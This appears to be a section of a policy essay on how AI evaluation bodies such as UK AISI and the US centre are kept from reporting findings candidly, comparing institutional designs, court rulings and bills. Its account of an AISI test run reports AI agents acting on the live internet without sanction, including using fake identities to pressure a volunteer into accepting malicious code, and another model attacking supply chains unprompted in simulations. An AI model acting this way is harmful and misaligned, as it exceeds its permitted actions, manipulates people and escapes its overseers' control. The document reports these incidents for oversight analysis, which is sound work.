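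The institute's August 2026 report on unsanctioned actions by AI agents is a rare case where some of the timing is public. OpenAI learned of the incident from UK AISI on 3 August, and Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, was quoting from the published technical report on 5 August. If OpenAI first heard about it on the 3rd, it had at most two days to object, which left little time for long negotiations over wording. But this was an urgent security incident, and a company may have much longer to comment on an ordinary evaluation.

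Companies can also affect a finding by limiting the time for tests. UK AISI's quickest automated tests take a few days to run and up to two weeks to check and report. Its most thorough tier, which can include uplift studies with human participants, takes several weeks. A company that supplied its model two weeks before release would rule out such a study without refusing anything. Without time to look for substantial uplift, the testers could truthfully report that they had found no evidence of it.

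Evaluators' findings also depend on the type of access they get. UK AISI wants a version of the model without safeguards, because otherwise a refusal may hide what the model can do. In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute found that testers usually had to send requests to a model through the company's own interface and could not inspect its training data. It also cited reports that three of the four major developers had failed to provide the early access UK AISI had requested. Narayan's evidence in July 2026 showed that access had improved since then, but it is still voluntary.

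Companies may never need to threaten to withdraw early access to their models. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* reports a parliamentary exchange in which the government's spokesperson said developers respected UK AISI and "that is why it has early access". That may be true, and developers may respect the institute because its testers are good at finding faults. But a manager who believes that access depends on the companies' goodwill has a reason to avoid arguing with one of them over how a finding is worded.

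### Which models get tested, and who can afford it

Evaluation bodies cannot test everything. UK AISI said in 2024 that it chose models by their likely risk, based on factors such as training compute and how widely available they would be. Even when applied honestly, such criteria can miss a smaller model with an unexpected ability. An official who would rather not know about a particular model can also use them to avoid testing it, by saying that another model seemed more urgent.

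The US centre's budget further limits its choices. Suppose a careful uplift study costs $500,000. The Associated Press puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, which would fund 20 such studies a year if the centre spent nothing on anything else. Its British counterpart has about eight times the budget and could run about 160 on the same basis. A manager at the US centre who turned down the novices' study as too expensive might well be telling the truth, and the tester would find it hard to show otherwise.

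The US government can do more than the centre's own budget suggests, because evaluators from other agencies sometimes join its tests. The June order may involve those agencies further, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing funds. Agencies may therefore have to cut other work to fund the classified process. A department could also punish an unwelcome report by cutting the next year's budget, although no such cut is publicly known.

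### Findings that embarrass a company

UK AISI has published unwelcome news about American companies, but some of its findings may also have pleased them. Its report on Mythos Preview warned that the model could carry out attacks, but as Willison noted, it also supported Anthropic's claim that the model was exceptionally good at finding security flaws. A company that sells security tools to defenders can advertise a result like that. After the August incident, some commentators wondered whether the companies had staged a stunt to show off their products, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Nothing in the institute's account supports that theory, but the suspicion shows how easily people can see a dangerous ability as a selling point.

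The institute's finding on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is harder to read as an advertisement. On 28 September 2026, UK AISI reported that in simulations the model carried out unsanctioned attack activity on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Few customers want a model that attacks targets without being asked, even if they may pay for one that is good at hacking. The British government had a memorandum with OpenAI and was working with it at the Ministry of Justice, so the report is fairly good evidence that a close relationship does not always prevent criticism.

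The report came 25 days after OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's safety document for the model. UK AISI may have needed the time to check its results, or the delay may have suited the company. Customers can still learn about risks from a late report, but people outside government can't use it to judge the launch when it happens.

### Findings that embarrass a foreign rival

By contrast, the five model evaluations that the US centre is known to have published between its renaming in June 2025 and July 2026 all concern Chinese models. If half of its completed tests had been on American models and it had chosen five at random to publish, the chance of all five being Chinese would be about 3%, so on that assumption the centre probably did not choose at random.

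Politics is one possible explanation, and the access agreements are another. The centre can download an open-weight Chinese model and test it without the developer's help. To test an unreleased American model, it usually needs the company's cooperation, and it may have promised confidentiality in return. UK AISI has published findings about Anthropic and OpenAI, which both give it early access, and this weakens the second explanation. However, the American terms could be stricter, and outsiders cannot check because they are secret.

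The centre's two DeepSeek evaluations can be criticised for their framing as well as their choice of subject. It titled the September 2025 report *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, according to Budd's footnotes, so readers saw the conclusion before the evidence. The test for Communist Party narratives could detect a slant towards Beijing but not towards Washington. The American models were the standard of comparison, so their own failures were never presented as the main finding.

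The centre could reply that a business choosing between Chinese and American models needs this comparison. A title also cannot produce a gap as large as 94% against 8% in how often the models complied with malicious requests after a jailbreak. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, the report of May 2026, has a neutral title, so it avoids the complaint about announcing the verdict first. These are good defences of the measurements, but the choice of models could still give a misleading impression of where the risks are, even if the numbers are accurate.

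### Findings that embarrass the evaluator's own government

The closest example is the August disclosure by the UK's AI Security Institute. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cyber test. In ten of them, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet. Most of the 19 actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent used fake identities to pressure a volunteer to accept malicious code into a real software project. The volunteer refused, and the institute found no evidence of harm.

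The institute admitted several mistakes. It had deliberately allowed internet access and had not reconsidered that decision quickly enough as models improved. Some of its instructions to the agents were wrong, and it had no system for watching the test as it ran. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, "You just don't test without monitoring." The institute published its account of these mistakes within about a week of discovering the problem and planned an outside review by METR, an independent testing organisation.

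The report was candid, but the institute could not easily have kept the incident secret. The agents had left traces on GitHub, a public website for sharing code, and the institute had to contact the people they had targeted. The report also described the episode in terms fairly favourable to the institute, calling it "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover", whereas Willison described a government institute that had accidentally attacked other organisations. The mistakes were also the testers' own, so a minister could regret them without having to change any policy.

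The institute declined Scientific American's requests for interviews, and the government did not make its staff available. Parliament also had trouble getting a meeting. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained to the institute's director in September that a July request to meet had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The institute had then offered a date when members would be away. Without a meeting, the committee could not put precise questions to the testers. There is no reason to think anyone was hiding a particular finding from the committee, which wanted help with an inquiry into AI and the workforce, and the institute was dealing with a security incident for part of that time.

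No clear case has come to light of either body publishing a result that contradicted its own government's policy. Narayan told Parliament in March 2026 that Anthropic was building an assistant for the government's main website, and the Ada Lovelace Institute had suggested two years earlier that UK AISI study systems the government was trying out. If UK AISI found that the assistant gave dangerous advice, its report would embarrass both the company and the minister who chose the assistant. The lack of such reports might mean that the government's systems are safe, that UK AISI hasn't tested them, or that somebody decided not to publish the findings.

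## Which institutional designs protect candid reporting, and what do they cost?

An evaluation body that is further from ministers can usually publish more freely, but its staff see fewer secrets and are less likely to change a minister's mind. No design blocks every kind of pressure. In the United States, *Trump v. Slaughter* has also narrowed the options by letting the president dismiss the heads of agencies with executive power. A law that requires a body to publish its findings may now do more for candid reporting than one that protects its head from dismissal.

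### A unit inside a ministry

UK AISI and the US centre both have this design. It keeps AI companies from controlling the tests but does little to prevent political pressure, because the department controls the budget, the senior appointments and usually the decision to publish. In return, the evaluators can work with security agencies, and a minister who trusts them may read their report the same day.

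In June 2026, White House officials reportedly stopped the US centre from publishing assessments. They did not need to change a law or dismiss a tester to do so. Outsiders also had difficulty telling who was responsible. Budd addressed or copied his letter of protest to seven officials, including the Commerce Secretary, the Treasury Secretary and the president's chief of staff.

UK AISI's critical report on GPT-6 Astra relied on ministers' goodwill, which they could withdraw without asking Parliament.

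### A board with protected members

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American transport accidents. It determines their probable cause and recommends changes, but has no regulatory authority, according to CBS News' *NTSB member who responded to D.C. midair crash fired by White House*. An AI evaluation body also reports dangers it cannot order anyone to fix.

The NTSB has five members, three from the president's party and two from the other. Congress allowed the president to remove them only for cause, meaning on set grounds such as neglect of duty. Having five voting members makes it harder to influence a finding by threatening one of them.

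The Trump administration fired Alvin Brown, the NTSB's Democratic vice chair, in May 2025. In March 2026 it fired Todd Inman, a Republican whose term ran to the end of 2027. Inman said he had received no explanation. Three days after the firing, the White House accused him of drinking on the job, harassing staff and missing at least half of the board's meetings, according to *White House says it fired NTSB member over misconduct* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times. Inman denied the accusations and called the firing "a political hit job".

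Neither report links the dismissals to an accident finding, so the dismissals are evidence of how weak the members' protection had become but not of interference with an investigation. Brown challenged the firing in court and lost. Moore (2026) reported the decision in November on RedState, a conservative site, in *Judge Upholds Trump's Firing of NTSB Official, Rejects Racial Discrimination Claim*.

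Board seats also take a long time to fill. The Senate confirmed Brown's replacement, a former airline safety executive, about nine months after the firing. In August 2026, the vice chairman's planned retirement threatened to leave only three members (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring*). By law, the board cannot act without a quorum, a minimum number of participating members. A president might therefore be able to silence an AI board without persuading anyone, by leaving its seats empty.

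### What *Trump v. Slaughter* decided

In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. Trump had told her that her continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The law let him remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and he had not accused her of any of these.

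The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) upheld the firing. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, who needs officials to help carry out the laws and must be able to remove them because he is responsible for them. In 1935 the Court had made an exception for the FTC because it regarded the commission's work as partly legislative and partly judicial. Roberts rejected that description, holding that the FTC's powers to issue binding rules, decide cases against companies and sue them are all executive.

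The majority also argued that if officials use power badly, voters need to know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". This argument applies to AI evaluators too, because the independent head of an evaluation body could publish an alarmist report and damage a company without answering to any elected official. The objection is weaker against a body that only reports than against one that issues orders, because elected officials can ignore a report. But they would find it hard to ignore a government warning about a biological weapon, even a mistaken one.

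The Court left several questions open. An agency that "exercises no part of the executive power" may still have protected leaders, and Roberts cited an earlier case that distinguished the power to sue from powers "of an investigative and informative nature". A body that only tests models and reports the results might qualify. But the earlier case described those powers as helping Congress to legislate, so a testing body that worked for Congress would have a better claim than one inside the Commerce Department. Brown's defeat is also a bad sign for such a body, since the NTSB mostly investigates and informs, though a higher court could disagree.

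If an American evaluation body could delay the release of a dangerous model, companies and officials would have to take its findings seriously. But it would almost certainly be exercising executive power, so the president could fire its head at will. Limiting the body to publishing reports might make its head safer but its reports easier to ignore.

A second option is to limit the removal of "inferior officers", who work under a superior such as a department head. The Court has twice allowed Congress to do this for some inferior officers whom department heads appoint, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The Commerce Secretary chooses the US centre's director, so Congress might be able to protect that post even if it cannot protect a board the president appoints. According to the briefing, however, *Slaughter*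 casts doubt on those precedents and may also affect the tenure of ordinary civil servants.

On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve because of the central bank's distinct history. A new AI body would not have two centuries of precedent to support the same protection.

### A legal duty to publish

Congress could require evaluators' findings to be published instead of protecting the evaluators' jobs. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedural rules for agencies, and a duty to publish would probably count as one. For example, a law could require the US centre to publish a summary of every completed evaluation within 30 days of the model's release, omitting only classified or commercially secret details and listing what it omitted.

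If the president fired the director for complying, the next director would have the same duty. The duty would probably also survive if a court struck down a removal clause in the same law. In *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court noted that in earlier cases it had struck down only the unlawful removal clause and left the rest of the statute in force.

A reluctant director could avoid the duty by classifying more material or declaring a study incomplete. Somebody would also need the right to go to court over a missed deadline. Developers might offer the centre less if they knew every test would end in a public report.

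On a board, the voting rule matters as much as the duty. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a supermajority before an agency acts, although this might slow the agency or leave it unable to act. Suppose a five-member board has to decide whether to publish the 40-point result. Any two members can block publication if publishing takes four votes, or force it if withholding takes four.

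### Contractors and universities as hosts

A federally funded research and development centre is an organisation that a contractor, often a university or nonprofit, runs for the government under a long-term agreement. Most of the Energy Department's national laboratories work this way. The contractor employs the scientists, so a minister who dislikes a finding cannot dismiss the person who wrote it. With a long agreement, the contractor also has less reason to worry about renewal than a firm on short contracts, such as Faculty. But the sponsoring department still funds the centre and can use the agreement to give itself control over publication.

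This design may make hiring easier, because the contractor does not have to follow civil service pay scales, but it makes responsibility harder to trace. If the 40-point result was never published, the department could blame the contractor's quality checks, and the contractor could blame the department's confidentiality terms.

Housing testers in a university puts more distance between them and the minister. Academics expect to publish, and a tenured professor has little to fear from a government that does not employ her. However, her university may still want grants from the developer, and she would probably lack the security clearance to read intelligence about who might misuse the model. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argued in November 2026 that outside testers lack the capacity and clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes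 Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. He was promoting a bill to give such reviews to the National Security Agency (NSA), but outside testers do face this difficulty.

| Design | What it blocks best | What remains | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit inside a ministry | Company control of the tests | Ministers' control of posts, money and publication | The public may hear only what ministers allow |
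| Statutory body with a duty to publish | Quiet shelving of a finding | Classification, delay and budget cuts | Companies may share less |
| Board with protected members | Pressure on a single head | Empty seats and, in the US, dismissal by the president | Slow appointments and decisions |
| Research centre run by a contractor | A minister's direct power over the tester's job | The contract's terms and renewal | Unclear responsibility |
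| University host | Orders from ministers | Dependence on grants and on companies for access | Few secrets and little access to ministers |

Paying testers from a central fund, as in the Gujarat experiment, could make any of these designs more resistant to pressure from companies, but it would not protect testers from whoever controlled the fund.

### The bills before Congress

The most advanced American proposal is H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 18 June 2026, and the House science committee advanced it a week later, according to AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). Roll Call (2026) reported that the vote was unanimous. The bill would write the US centre into law, rename it again and authorise $20 million a year, twice the maximum that Congress appropriated for fiscal 2026. That would be about a quarter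 of UK AISI's budget.

H.R. 9363 would make the centre harder to abolish by putting it in statute, but it would do little to protect candid reporting. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), a replacement text dated three days before the vote, would have the Commerce Secretary appoint the director. It has no clause on removing the director, even though Congress might still be able to protect this kind of post. The centre would also close after five years unless Congress renewed it.

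Under the clause headed "Optional publication", the director "may" release an evaluation if he considers it appropriate. This is a slight improvement on June 2026, because the law would give the choice to the director rather than the White House. But the director could still lose his job for publishing lawfully, and the law would let him protect it by publishing nothing.

The bill would also bar the centre from publishing any information a company provides unless the company consents. It is unclear whether this would cover the 40-point result, because the company would have supplied the model but the testers would have produced the number. The company could argue that it had a veto, but the maker of a Chinese model that the centre had downloaded could not. The law could therefore reinforce the centre's habit of publishing only about Chinese models.

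These terms address the risk that companies may refuse to share their models if testers report candidly. For the same reason, the text forbids governments to use the information to regulate the company that provided it. That would make testing less threatening to developers, but testers would have less reason to think that a frank report would change anything.

The Secretary could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the usual rules on appointment and pay, at salaries up to the vice president's. That would help with slow hiring. The text does not cover how the department could dismiss these experts, so they would have to check what appeal rights came with the post before relying on them.

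Other proposals take different approaches:

| Proposal | Relevant provision | Status |
|---|---|---|
| S. 3952, Future of AI Innovation Act | Would authorise the US centre within NIST | In a Senate committee since February 2026 |
| Great American AI Act, discussion draft | Commerce Secretary would appoint the director; $100 million a year for three years | Authors split it into separate bills |
| American AI Security Act | NSA would review powerful models before release | Introduced in the House in November 2026 |
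| ROOT CAUSE Act | Would create a board to investigate major cyber incidents, including some involving AI | Introduced in the House |

The Senate bill, from Republican Todd Young and Democrat Maria Cantwell, would also set up test facilities with the national laboratories, according to the Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026). Congress.wiki's *Establish artificial intelligence standards, metrics, and evaluation tools* (2026) recorded the bill's referral to committee.

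Obernolte wrote the draft Great American AI Act with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) described the clause on the director, and FedScoop reported the funding, which would be slightly more than UK AISI receives.

The ROOT CAUSE Act is the closest of these to an NTSB for AI. According to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, the board would have no regulatory power and nobody would face liability because of its findings, which should make companies more willing to talk. But the board would be part of the federal cybersecurity agency, and a majority of its members would have to vote to open each investigation. It would also start work after an attack, whereas the novices' study is an attempt to prevent one.

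None of the bills in the Obernolte and Trahan package had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In late November, the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported that Obernolte still hoped to pass the package before the new Congress met on 3 January 2027 (*Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ*, 2026). Bills not passed by then will lapse. Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, and Trahan was already rewriting a related bill on company safety rules, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), perhaps without Obernolte (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

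eWeek reported in 2026 that the British government was considering a legal basis for testing models before release. A law requiring companies to hand over their models would free UK AISI from relying on their goodwill. It would not stop a minister from withholding the results unless it also covered publication.

### Smaller devices

Evaluation bodies could adopt some safeguards without a new law. These safeguards work best if everybody agrees to them before a dispute begins. Britain wrote its principles of scientific advice only after the government dismissed one of its advisers, David Nutt, in 2009.

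The first device is a fixed publication deadline. If the centre had to publish 30 days after a model's release, the tester's superior could not delay the 40-point result indefinitely, but customers would still go without it for a month. A deadline can also help the developer, depending on what happens when it passes. Under Gottheimer's bill, a developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model, but could go ahead if the government failed to finish its review in time. MeriTalk reports a limit of 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension. An official who wanted to spare the company might only need to start a slow test too late to finish within the limit.

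A signed technical annex would separate the measurements from the summary. The tester would sign a page stating how many novices succeeded with and without the model, and nobody could change it without her agreement. Her superiors could still write "some" in the summary, but any reader could compare the word with the numbers. The annex would not help a minister who reads only the summary's first paragraph. The company would also learn from the signature who found the problem, which may worry a tester who hopes to work there. To avoid this, the body could publish the page without her name and keep the name in its files.

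A recorded dissent lets a tester who loses the argument attach a short written objection that stays with the report wherever it goes. Such a record would have been useful after Hurricane Dorian, when officials disagreed about whether anyone had objected to the draft statement. Recording a dissent costs almost nothing, but if testers attached one to every report, ministers would soon stop reading them. Some superiors might also avoid putting awkward questions in writing if they expected a committee to read the file later.

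An integrity officer could decide whether an edit was misleading while there was still time to reverse it. The officer would need authority over everyone who might apply pressure, which NOAA's integrity policy did not provide in the Dorian case. H.R. 9363 would not create such a post. The House Science Committee text would have the director apply NIST's internal publication reviews where he considered that practicable and appropriate, so the decision would stay within the chain of command.

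Reporting directly to the legislature would bypass the department. The same text would let the centre's director send assessments directly to the National Security Council and the White House science office. That would help if the Commerce Secretary were softening a report, but not if the pressure came from the White House. Congress would get only an annual report written by the Secretary, which would not have to include the results for any particular model.

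A stronger version would require the director to send every completed evaluation to the relevant committees of both chambers, with a classified annex where necessary. Committee members would then know which studies existed and could ask about them. But the Supreme Court warned in *Slaughter* that insulating an agency from the president often makes it more subservient to Congress, and a committee chair with a large AI company in the district might prefer vague findings as much as a minister would.
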